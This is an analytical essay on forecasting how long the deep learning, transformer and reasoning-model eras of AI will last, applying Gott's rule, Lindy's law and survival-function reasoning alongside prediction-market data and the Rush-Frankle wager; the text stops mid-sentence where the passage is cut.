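# Using the lifetimes of past technologies to forecast how long the deep learning era will last

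## The argument from past lifetimes and the three AI eras it is applied to

Technology forecasters sometimes estimate how long an approach will keep its lead from how long it has led so far and how long comparable approaches led before they were replaced. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural candidate for this method because it has improved fast under one broad approach, deep learning. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, general-purpose AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple prompt. Leading systems now do both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts. But earlier approaches also led AI before losing their place. Symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for handling stored knowledge, dominated from the 1950s to the late 1980s,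 according to François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025 edition). Forecasters therefore have reason to ask when deep learning will lose its lead and how fast AI will progress after that.

The answer matters most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own research. These often assume that current returns persist, meaning the gain in AI capability from a given proportional increase in computing power and research effort, at today's rate. Suppose AI systems take over much of the work in a laboratory and research effort doubles. If a doubling still buys what it buys today, better systems arrive sooner and add more effort in turn. If deep learning has run down and a doubling buys half as much, the same automation gives half the push, and the feedback may fade instead of growing. A forecast of self-accelerating research in the 2030s therefore depends on deep learning, or an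 equally productive successor, still paying out in the 2030s. (Automated researchers might also find that successor sooner, which cuts the other way.)

### Neural networks, deep learning, transformers and reasoning models

A neural network is a program in which many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, pass numbers to one another. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. The weights start out random. A training procedure measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, and nobody writes rules for the task.

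Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of neurons, often tens or hundreds. The layers let the network find useful features of the data by itself. In an image network, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Older machine learning methods needed people to identify the features. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2024) gives the example of a medical scan, which someone had to describe in terms such as "inflammation" before the system could use it. Deep learning also runs well on chips that do many calculations in parallel, so it could use a growing supply of computing power.

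A transformer is a type of deep network built around attention, which estimates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was tired," the word "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wet," "it" refers to the road. Attention lets the network use the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text.

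A reasoning model is typically a large language model trained further to work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. During this training, developers reward the model for correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The finished model uses more computing power on each question. OpenAI (2024) released the first prominent example, o1-preview, and reported that a model in the new series solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

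### When each era began

An era is a period in which one technical approach produces the best results in a field. The usual starting point for deep learning is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to label photographs. A deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Most of computer vision switched to deep networks within a few years. Transformers date from June 2017, when *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper from a team at Google, reported record results in machine translation. Reasoning models date from the release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024.

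| Era | Start | Age in December 2026 | Rival start | Age from rival start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | ImageNet contest, 2012 | 14.2 years | 2006 or 2010 | about 20 or 16 years |
| Transformers | Google paper, June 2017 | 9.5 years | 2019 or 2020, for the scaling of language models | about 8 or 7 years |
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.2 years | | |

There are reasonable arguments for other start dates for the deep learning era. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a practical way to train deep networks, and the name "deep learning" caught on afterward. But deep networks did not yet hold the best results in much of AI, so 2006 works better as the date of an invention than as the start of an era. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander dates the start of modern deep learning to 2010.

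The 2019 and 2020 dates mark the start of a slightly different period, in which laboratories improved language models mainly by making them bigger. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander says most people "sort of arbitrarily" start this period in 2019, the year of OpenAI's GPT-2. The case for 2020 is that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that year, which describe how a language model's predictions improve with more computing power, more data and a larger network. These may be better starting dates for someone who cares about current returns, since they mark when the practice that produces those returns began.

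Dating deep learning from 2006 makes it over 40% older, and dating the language model era from 2020 instead of 2017 makes it over a quarter younger. Any estimate that is proportional to an era's age changes by the same percentage.

### Eras inside eras

The three eras are nested, since nearly all of today's reasoning models are transformers and every transformer is a deep neural network. Alexander compares them to an evolutionary tree, in which a new kind of AI might share a recent ancestor with today's chatbots or only a distant one. So an inner era can end while the outer one continues. This has already happened within deep learning. Before 2017 the best language systems were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, and then transformers replaced them.

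Because transformers are a type of deep learning, they lose their lead if deep learning does. A forecaster who gives deep learning a 30% chance of losing its lead by 2035 must therefore give transformers at least a 30% chance. Reasoning models are less closely tied to transformers, because developers could train another kind of network to write out its reasoning, and reasoning models would then outlast the transformer.

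Scholars disagree about how broadly to define an era. Dhar divides the history of AI into expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and a "general intelligence" paradigm of models that developers train once, on very broad data, and then use for many tasks. On that scheme the deep learning era has already ended, although Dhar notes that the newer models are still deep neural networks. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* defines the current paradigm much more broadly, as all data-driven machine learning. Dhar dates the turn toward machine learning to the late 1980s and 1990s, so the same chatbot can belong to an era a few years old or one more than three decades old, depending on the scheme. Neither scheme is wrong, but a forecaster who uses the narrow one to measure the present era and the broad one to measure past eras will get a meaningless answer.

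### Paradigms and S-curves

Economics has a standard theory of how technology moves in distinct eras. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, adapted Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work for long periods within a shared framework, or paradigm, and occasionally replace it. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe the engineering equivalent, a technological paradigm, as a body of practice, a body of shared understanding and often a common notion of what the product should look like. Engineers use these to judge which problems are worth attacking and which kinds of solution to try. Technology then improves along a fairly steady path, which Dosi calls a trajectory. Dosi and Nelson call progress along it "normal", however large or fast, and keep "radical innovation" for a change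 of paradigm.

A change of paradigm can alter what counts as progress. Engineers working with vacuum tubes tried to improve heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. Once solid-state components such as transistors arrived, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturization became enormously important. Forecasters who rely on a measure chosen during one era may therefore notice the next era late or measure it poorly.

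The theory also gives a reason for eras to last. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes learning as local and cumulative, meaning that firms mostly search close to the techniques they already use and build on their own past experience. A rival approach starts without that know-how, so it can be better in principle and still lose for years. But the theory doesn't predict how long an era will last. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a summary of Dosi's 1982 paper, Dosi had no mathematical model for predicting a particular paradigm and conceded that the parallel between science and technology may be weak.

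The S-curve describes the usual shape of improvement within a paradigm. Performance rises slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as the approach nears some limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If $P$ is performance, $E$ is cumulative effort and $L$ is the limit, then

$$\frac{dP}{dE} = kP\left(1 - \frac{P}{L}\right)$$

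where $k$ sets the speed. The left-hand side is the return on a little more effort. It peaks when performance reaches half the limit, and by 90% of the limit it has dropped to 36% of that peak. Early on, when $P$ is far below $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the limit hardly affects the curve. Data from that stretch look the same whether the ceiling is near or far away, so fitting an S-curve to a trend that hasn't bent yet says little about when it will. Slides for a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the S-curve as a tool for asking questions and "not a magic forecasting tool".

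Another problem is that the horizontal axis measures effort, while a lifetime is measured in years. If effort doubles every year, each new year uses about as much as all previous years combined. Computing power for AI has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ calculations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Fourteen years of deep learning may therefore have moved it much further along its curve than fourteen years of level funding would move another technology. That makes an earlier end more likely, although the same money can also fund a search for successors.

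When one S-curve flattens, a new paradigm may start another. Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, then turbojets took over and improved in turn, so the record kept rising. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and Alexander's explanation is that nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type of engine.

### The argument in four premises

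The case for using past lifetimes to forecast the end of the AI eras rests on these claims:

1. Technical approaches have finite lifetimes.
2. The AI eras resemble past cases closely enough for the lifetimes of those cases to be a guide.
3. An era's age, together with past lifetimes, yields a probability that it will end by a given date.
4. When an era ends, returns fall unless a successor is ready.

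Few people deny that technologies have finite lifetimes, but that premise alone doesn't show when an era will end. Alexander collects forecasts that went wrong by treating an eventual slowdown as an imminent one. Year after year, official energy projections showed the growth of solar power leveling off, but it kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady, but in many countries they kept falling. The deep learning era might also end without a clear final date. Chollet thinks people may not be using neural networks many decades from now, but he expects whatever they do use to "directly inherit" from deep learning.

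Most of the disagreement is about how closely the AI eras resemble past technologies. Dhar's history of AI supports the resemblance because it fits the pattern Dosi's theory predicts. Expert systems stalled because extracting rules from human experts was slow and the results were brittle. Machine learning removed that obstacle but was held back by the need to hand-craft features, which deep learning then largely removed. Dhar warns against assuming that the field has now found the right paradigm. Karen Hao's 2019 claim in MIT Technology Review that a different technique has dominated AI each decade also supports the resemblance. One difference is that engineers could work out roughly where a ramjet's performance would peak, but nobody can yet do the same for deep learning. The field also has far more money and people than in any earlier era of AI, which could prolong the deep learning era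 or exhaust its potential sooner. Past lifetimes are therefore relevant, but the resemblance is too loose to settle which ones should count most.

Dosi and Nelson, the economists who developed the theory, raise an objection to turning lifetimes into a probability. They accept that trajectories reduce uncertainty about where a technology is heading, but deny that they turn it into risk that anyone can calculate. Alexander takes nearly the opposite view, that someone who knows nothing about the process should still have a default estimate and can get one from the age of the trend (about nine more years for transformers, as of 2026). These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Dosi and Nelson have in mind people who extend a trend to predict dates, costs and winners. Using a base rate requires only that the present era be a fair draw from the set of past ones. Whether it is a fair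 draw depends on the resemblance premise, so a probability from this method can't be more reliable than the choice of comparison cases.

Forecasters most easily skip the premise about returns. An era can end because something better arrives, and then progress speeds up. Even if deep learning or the transformer reaches its limit before a successor arrives, Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try existing proposals, after which scaling resumes from where it stopped. The airspeed record is a counterexample, because the old approach reached its limit and no successor followed. AI companies do have a stronger motive to fund a successor, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into infrastructure. But Alexander also argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still improves results. If he is right, the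 candidates will be largely untested at scale when the laboratories need them, and his estimate of a few months looks optimistic.

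## Stating what counts as the end of an era

A forecast that the transformer era will end by 2032 means little until the forecaster says what event would count as the end. Suppose that by 2027 most new models combine attention with a component that needs less computation, that from 2031 doubling computing power and research effort yields half as much improvement as it does today, and that in 2036 a rival design starts producing the best results. The forecast is right if either of the first two events counts as the end of the era, and wrong if only the third does.

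An era can end by displacement, exhaustion or absorption. In displacement, a rival approach starts producing the best results. In exhaustion, the old approach still leads, but further inputs yield much less improvement. In absorption, developers merge new components into the old approach, so there is no clear end date. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the airspeed record stopped rising even though nothing had replaced the jet engine.

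### Tests for displacement, exhaustion and absorption

Displacement is the easiest to test. A forecaster lists some benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and checks on a set date whether systems built without the old approach hold the top score on most of them. Public leaderboards provide the scores, and developers' technical reports describe the designs. *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, a market on Manifold, a prediction site where users bet play money, applied a strict version of this test to transformers. A replacement had to use no attention layers and show more promising gains from scaling. Practitioners had to recognize it as superior, and several leading models had to use it. Nothing qualified by the end of 2024, and the market resolved to "no".

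A better approach will never top a leaderboard if no laboratory pays to train it at full size. One trader gave this as a reason to bet on transformers in Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art, the best results so far). The trader doubted that laboratories would pay for a large training run of a new architecture. A displacement test therefore measures what laboratories are willing to fund as well as which design is better.

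Exhaustion needs a measure of returns. Let $C$ be a capability score and $I$ the inputs, meaning computing power and research effort combined. Between two dates, the return per doubling of inputs is

$$r = \frac{C_2 - C_1}{\log_2(I_2/I_1)}$$

A forecaster could declare the old approach exhausted once $r$ has stayed below half its 2026 value for two years while that approach still leads. If a score rises 12 points while inputs grow 8-fold (three doublings), each doubling adds 4 points. If the score rises another 12 points over the next period of the same length while inputs grow 64-fold (six doublings), each doubling adds only 2. A chart of scores over time would show a straight line, even though the gain per doubling had halved.

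To run this test, a forecaster needs estimates of computing power and research staff, and a capability benchmark on which models still score well below the maximum. Scores on an easy benchmark flatten as models approach 100%, which can look like exhaustion even though the models are still improving. A record can also stay flat because spending stopped, which is Scott Alexander's explanation for the airspeed record. Dividing progress by inputs guards against mistaking a halt in spending for exhaustion, but only if inputs kept growing enough to give a measurable result.

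Absorption is harder to define because the old approach remains in use. One test is how much of it remains. For transformers, that could be the share of layers that use full self-attention, which is attention across all the text the model has access to. The era would end when the typical leading open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download) used full self-attention in fewer than half its layers. Developers usually publish the layer structure along with the weights, so the data are easy to get. But this test treats all layers as equally important, and a few attention layers may do things that the rest of the network can't.

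The era of reasoning models could end through a different kind of absorption. If developers train every general-purpose model to reason step by step, the term "reasoning model" will no longer distinguish some models from others, and the era will end because the method spread everywhere. A forecaster who recorded that as a failure of reasoning models would badly misjudge their returns.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

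The outcome of a bet between two AI researchers could depend on how its terms are defined. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, bet against Jonathan Frankle, who was then at Harvard. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold market that tracks the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on January 1, 2027.

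Rush explained his side of the bet on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022), recorded for a Stanford course. He was interested in S4, a state space model, which carries a running summary of what it has read, much as older recurrent networks did. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that almost nothing important in the core design had changed. He said that code from 2017 was still fairly close to current practice. Frankle uses the same fact to support the other side of the bet. In a podcast that TubeGraph summarizes, he recalls that researchers proposed many small changes to the early transformers, yet today's models stay close to the original, which suggests that the original design hit a "sweet spot."

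"I think I'm going to lose this bet," Rush said in 2022. Very large models take years of planning, so laboratories avoid risky changes. Chip designers also build for the transformer, which makes it faster and gives laboratories another reason to keep it. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. He took the "no" side partly because he hoped a small academic group could still come up with something radically new.

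The wording doesn't settle which models count as transformers or which tasks to include. Chris Potts, the podcast's host, asked about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into a finished output. Rush wasn't sure whether one made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. On Manifold, a user asked about mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through a few of many specialized subnetworks. Another user reported Rush's answer that such a model is a transformer if its experts are. The phrase "most benchmarked tasks" comes with no list of tasks, and it's unclear whether a test in which a model repairs software counts as language processing.

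As of early December 2026, the bet has less than four weeks left, and Frankle is very likely to win. No attention-free model has achieved the best results in language. Rush could now win only if a leading model were ruled to mix in so many other components that it is no longer "Transformer-like," and his answer about mixtures of experts suggests he wouldn't insist on such a ruling.

### Why the forecasting sites disagree

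A question opened in 2024 on Metaculus, where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets, has almost the same content and deadline as the wager. In October 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a probability of 98%. Six months later, Manifold's market on the wager stood at 64%, with 129 traders.

Both sites also host related questions. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) had a December 2025 deadline. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers fields beyond language, such as computer vision, and counts adoption as well as benchmark results.

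| Question | Date of estimate | Chance that transformers keep their place |
|---|---|---|
| will_aldred and elifland's Metaculus question: "transformer models" lead in language on January 1, 2027 | October 2024 | 72% |
| The same question on Metaculus | October 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold: a "Transformer-like model" leads in language on January 1, 2027 | August 2025 | 56% |
| The same market on Manifold | April 2026 | 64% |
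| Metaculus: "transformer derived" designs lead in language in December 2025 | November 2025 | 94% |
| Manifold: transformers stay dominant across several fields through 2027 | April 2026 | 85% |

The literal wording makes the disagreement worse. Every transformer is also "Transformer-like," so if the Metaculus statement is true, so is the statement in the wager. Manifold's probability should therefore be at least as high as Metaculus's, but it was 34 points lower. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because Manifold was even lower, at 56%, two months before the 98% estimate.

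Vague wording could explain part of the gap, if some Manifold traders were betting on how Rush and Frankle would settle a borderline case. One commenter on Manifold asked about hybrids such as Jamba, a model that alternates attention with state space layers. The user who asked about mixtures of experts complained that the wager's page gave no details. But the replies leaned toward a broad definition, which favors Frankle, and forecasters on Metaculus faced the same borderline cases under narrower wording. The one trader who explained abandoning the "no" side didn't mention definitions, and had come to expect researchers to work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, instead of searching for new architectures.

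More likely, the estimates are noisy. In November 2025 Metaculus gave a 94% chance that "transformer derived" designs would lead the following month, and a 98% chance that "transformer models" would lead thirteen months later. The tasks differ slightly, but the first forecast should have been the higher one because its wording was broader and its date was earlier.

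## Estimating the time left from age alone

Forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus gave noisy answers even to a narrow question about transformers. The age-only rule needs much less judgment, because its only input is how long an era has already lasted. It gives the era an even chance of lasting at least as long again. We can also use it to calculate the chance that the era will end within any number of years.

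### Survival functions and hazard rates

The survival function, $S(t)$, is the probability that a lifetime exceeds $t$ years. The hazard rate, $\lambda(t)$, is the chance per year that an era ends, given that it has lasted until $t$. Either one determines the other:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

With a steady hazard of 10% per year, for example, 61% of eras last beyond five years and 37% last beyond ten.

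A forecaster who knows that an era is $a$ years old can rule out every lifetime shorter than $a$. Dividing by $S(a)$ rescales the probabilities that are left:

$$P(\text{lasts at least } y \text{ more years}) = \frac{S(a+y)}{S(a)}$$

Conditional survival is the chance that an era that has reached one age will reach a later one. Suppose half of all eras last beyond ten years and a fifth last beyond twenty. An era that has reached age ten then has a 40% chance of reaching twenty (0.2 divided by 0.5).

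If the hazard is constant and known, age drops out of this formula. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) gives the example of radioactive particles: an old particle is no more likely to decay in the next hour than a new one. Age helps a forecaster only if the hazard changes as the era gets older, or if the forecaster is unsure what the hazard is.

### Gott's rule

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott on how he found the rule. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing made the timing of his visit special, so there was an even chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long, so he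 gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

The general version works the same way. Let $T$ be the full lifetime, and suppose the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The age is then $a = XT$, where $X$ is a random fraction between 0 and 1, and the time left is $T - a = a(1/X - 1)$. The time left is at least $Y$ times the age whenever $X$ is no more than $1/(1+Y)$, so

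$$P(\text{future} \geq Y \times \text{age}) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Setting $Y = y/a$ and subtracting from 1 gives a form that is easier to use:

$$P(\text{end within } y \text{ years}) = \frac{y}{a+y}$$

The chance that the era has ended reaches 25% after another third of its present age, 50% after another full present age, and 75% after another three times its present age. The probability of surviving to age $t$, $S(t)$, is proportional to $1/t$, so the hazard rate is $1/t$. A ten-year-old era has a hazard of 10% per year, which falls to 5% if the era reaches twenty.

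The same rule is often called Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after a story about comedians at Lindy's Deli in New York, and Ord was apparently the first to spell out its mathematical connection to Gott's work.

### What the rule gives for the AI eras

| Era | Age | Ends within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | 25% point | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
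| Deep learning | 14.2 years | 7% | 26% | 41% | 4.7 years (2031) | 2041 |
| Transformers | 9.5 years | 10% | 34% | 51% | 3.2 years (2030) | 2036 |
| Reasoning models | 2.2 years | 31% | 69% | 82% | 0.7 years (2027) | 2029 |

These dates move later the longer an era survives. Each additional year makes the era a year older and so moves its 50% point two years later. If deep learning still leads in December 2031, its 50% point will have moved from 2041 to 2051.

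The numbers are at least consistent with the transformer era being part of the deep learning era. Transformers can't outlast deep learning, and the rule gives them a higher chance of ending because they are younger.

But the rule doesn't specify which kind of ending it is about. Deep learning is 14.2 years old whichever ending a forecaster is worried about, so the rule gives displacement and exhaustion each a 26% chance of happening within five years. It also gives 26% for whichever comes first. These can't all be right unless the two endings nearly always happen together. If they were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be 45%. A forecaster therefore has to choose one of these events and apply the rule only to that.

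### Alexander's two forecasts

Scott Alexander applied the rule to two different events in May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, he asks how long the trend of improving AI will continue. Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old, which gives a 2/(7+2) = 22% chance that it ends within two years. He uses this estimate only as a default, and thinks understanding the process behind a trend is a better way to predict it.

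He supports the default with a thought experiment about two geysers. Signs beside them give their last eruptions as 100,000 years ago and ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect the second to erupt much sooner. Gott's rule gives the second geyser an 86% chance of erupting within an hour, and the first about one in 900 million. The intuition is sound, but much of its strength comes from the large difference in age. The oldest of the AI eras is only about six times as old as the youngest.

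In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander instead forecasts when an advance as large as transformers or deep learning will arrive. He counts nine years since transformers and sixteen since deep learning, which he dates to 2010. Dividing each age by three gives a 25% chance of another advance as large as transformers within about three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five.

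Alexander's 25% chance of a big advance within three years doesn't imply a 25% chance that the transformer era ends by then. A design as important as the transformer could appear in 2029 and take years to overtake it, or improve transformers without replacing them. Transformers could also stop yielding gains in 2029 with no comparable advance in sight.

He also thinks a new paradigm will arrive sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast, and he calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. This seems reasonable for when a new paradigm will arrive, but the effect of more researchers on when the current one will end is less clear, since they may find a rival sooner but also find more ways to improve the existing approach.

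Alexander's phrase for the time left in the scaling trend is "on average, another seven years." That is correct only if "average" means the median. The mean under Gott's rule is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{a}{a+y}\,dy = \infty$$

because the chance of a very long future shrinks too slowly. An era has a 1% chance of lasting at least another 99 times its present age, and a 0.1% chance of lasting at least another 999 times. Ord shows that for the mean time left always to equal the age, survival must fall with the square of time. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years, instead of 22%, and its median time left would be only 2.9 years. Popular statements of Lindy's law often don't say which version they intend.

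### Why uncertainty about the hazard gives the same pattern

Gott's argument relies on a randomly timed observation. Ord reaches nearly the same formula without one. Suppose that an era has a constant hazard $k$, but the forecaster doesn't know $k$ and considers every value from zero to some maximum $K$ equally likely. The forecaster's survival function is the average over those values:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$$

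Once $Kt$ is large, the exponential term is negligible and $S(t)$ is close to $1/(Kt)$. The probability that an era of age $a$ lasts at least another $y$ years is then about $a/(a+y)$, as in Gott's rule. This probability rises with age even though the era's hazard does not fall. An era with a high hazard would probably have ended already, so survival is evidence that the hazard is low.

This gives the rule a more believable foundation for AI, since a forecaster is unsure how likely deep learning is to end in a given year. It also shows how the results depend on which hazards the forecaster considers plausible. If the forecaster is sure that the hazard is at most 20% per year, deep learning's chance of ending within five years is 23%, close to the 26% from Gott's rule. For reasoning models, the same limit lowers the chance from 69% to 34%. Reasoning models have existed for only 2.2 years,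 which is little time to learn about their hazard, so the 69% mostly reflects the weight given to very high hazards at the start.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, warn about this problem. They derive the same formula for the chance that an event with an unknown constant rate doesn't occur, and say it performs particularly poorly when the observation period is short but prior knowledge suggests a long wait. Similarly, Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, wouldn't apply his rule to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. Someone who applied the rule to reasoning models in the week o1-preview came out would have made the same mistake, and put the chance of an end within five years above 99%. At 2.2 years the problem is smaller, but I expect it still distorts the result.

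A rising hazard can also produce the pattern. Suppose the hazard is $kt^\beta$, so that with $\beta = 1$ it doubles whenever the age doubles, and the forecaster is again unsure about $k$. Ord finds that survival eventually falls as $1/t^{\beta+1}$. The median time left still grows with age, even though the true hazard is rising, because each year of survival is also evidence that $k$ is small.

The pattern disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades if the hazard is certain to stay above some minimum. Either exception could apply to AI. Computing power has grown exponentially, and if the yearly chance of hitting a ceiling grows in proportion, a long run of success is no reason to expect a long future. Researchers might also produce enough new designs to keep the hazard at 5% per year or more. Gott's rule gives a hazard of 5% in 2032, when the deep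 learning era turns twenty, so its estimates for later years would be too low.

### How far the answer moves

Ord's results all belong to one family, in which survival falls as a power of time:

$$P(\text{end within } y \text{ years}) = 1 - \left(\frac{a}{a+y}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Gott's rule has an exponent, $\alpha$, of 1. The version in which the mean time left equals the age has an exponent of 2, and so does a hazard that rises in proportion to age. Ord also describes a model by the writer Nassim Taleb in which a thing's robustness drifts at random and the thing ends when its robustness falls below a threshold. This model has an exponent of ½. With that exponent, the median time left is three times the age.

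| Era and starting date | Ends within 5 years, α = ½ | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning from 2006 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Deep learning from 2012 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| Transformers from 2017 | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| Language model scaling from 2020 | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Reasoning models from 2024 | 45% | 69% | 91% |

Moving the start of deep learning from 2012 back to 2006 lowers the chance that the era ends within five years by 6 percentage points, while changing the exponent moves it by as much as 31 points. The start date therefore matters less than the exponent, at least when the candidate dates are only a few years apart. A much broader definition of the era has a larger effect than that six-year shift. If the era includes all data-driven machine learning and began around 1990, Gott's rule gives only a 12% chance that it ends within five years.

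One way to choose the exponent is to count events, as Sevilla and Erdil's formula does. If $S$ events have occurred in a window of $T$ years that opens with the first of them, the chance of no more events in the next $t$ years is $(1+t/T)^{-S}$. If deep learning in 2010 and transformers in 2017 are treated as two comparable advances, the window is about 16 years long and the chance of another such advance within five years is 42%. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Counting those as well raises the chance to 66%, so a forecaster still has to decide how big an advance must be to count.

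Forecasters must also choose how to measure age. Tom Davidson's forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was based partly on how long researchers had tried without success. Davidson mainly counted from the Dartmouth Conference in 1956, when, according to Epoch AI, serious attempts arguably began. He counted in calendar years, but in some versions he also counted each doubling of the computing power used to develop AI as another attempt.

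Measuring deep learning's age in doublings of computing power instead of years doesn't change the forecast if computing power keeps growing at its average pace since 2012. If growth slows to half that pace, the next five years contain only 2.5 years' worth of doublings, and the chance that the era ends in that time falls from 26% to 15%. If growth is twice as fast, the chance rises to 41%.

Measuring age by the total computing power used so far gives a very different answer. If that total doubles every year, Gott's rule gives an even chance that the era ends within one year and a 97% chance that it ends within five. Someone who had used this measure since 2012 would have expected the era to end soon every year and been wrong each time. That record is a good reason to reject the measure now, but it wasn't available to a forecaster in 2012 who knew only the era's age.

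### Caves's objection

Caves accepts Gott's arithmetic but denies that it supports predictions about anything whose age is known. His later paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), gives the example of a crowd at a baseball game. About half the people there are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a 60-year-old in the crowd an even chance of living to 120. Once we know the person is 60, the chance should be estimated from how long other people who reached 60 have lived.

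In general, the forecaster should use $S(a+y)/S(a)$, with whatever survival function seemed right before learning the age. This matches Gott's rule at every age only if $S(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$. Such a function has the same shape whether time is measured in days or centuries, so it has no built-in time scale. Caves concludes that the rule is the best choice when a forecaster can't identify any time scale, and unwarranted otherwise.

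Gott and Caves also disagree about how to derive Gott's rule. Gott starts by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of lifetime. He then reduces the weight on long lifetimes, because a random visitor to something long-lived would be unlikely to find it so young. Caves replies that a random visitor is also more likely to arrive during the lifetime of something long-lived, and that the two effects cancel exactly. In his view, a forecaster can arrive at Gott's rule only by favoring short lifetimes from the start.

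To test whether Gott believed his own predictions, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott answers that his rule applies to a random dog, and that Caves made these dogs special by picking the oldest. That defends the rule as a claim about all 24 dogs, but not as a claim about a particular case with a known age, such as one of the six dogs or deep learning.

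On the day Gott's 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% range for the time left, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. Of 313 world leaders in power that day, Gott counts 295 successes, 17 failures and one undecided case, assuming that none stays in office past age 100. This is close to the 95% he predicted. But the range is so wide that these results are weak evidence about the probabilities in the middle. For deep learning, the range runs from about four months to about 550 years.

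Estimates based on age alone can also be too high and too low equally often, yet still be far off. Ord shows that if someone estimates the time left at every moment of a thing's life, and always answers with its present age, half the estimates will be too high and half too low. This holds for any pattern of lifetimes, including human ones, but individual errors can be huge. A forum post, *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, applies this estimate to the wheeled changing huts that once stood on beaches, which lasted about 185 years. The implied total lifespan, twice the present age, was within 25% of the true one for only about a quarter of that time. The same fraction applies to any lifetime, because doubling the present age comes within 25% of the total only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through.

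### Adding a time scale

Gott replies to the objection about time scales that he doesn't assume there is none, only that he doesn't know what it is. This is a fair defense for the lifetime of an intelligent species, where nobody has other cases to look at, but it is weaker for AI. Large models take years to plan, which makes a very sudden displacement unlikely. At the other extreme, Gott's rule gives deep learning a 9% chance of lasting at least another 142 years, a probability few forecasters would accept for a computing technique.

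Caves's earlier paper shows how to add a time scale without throwing away the information in age. He sets the hazard to

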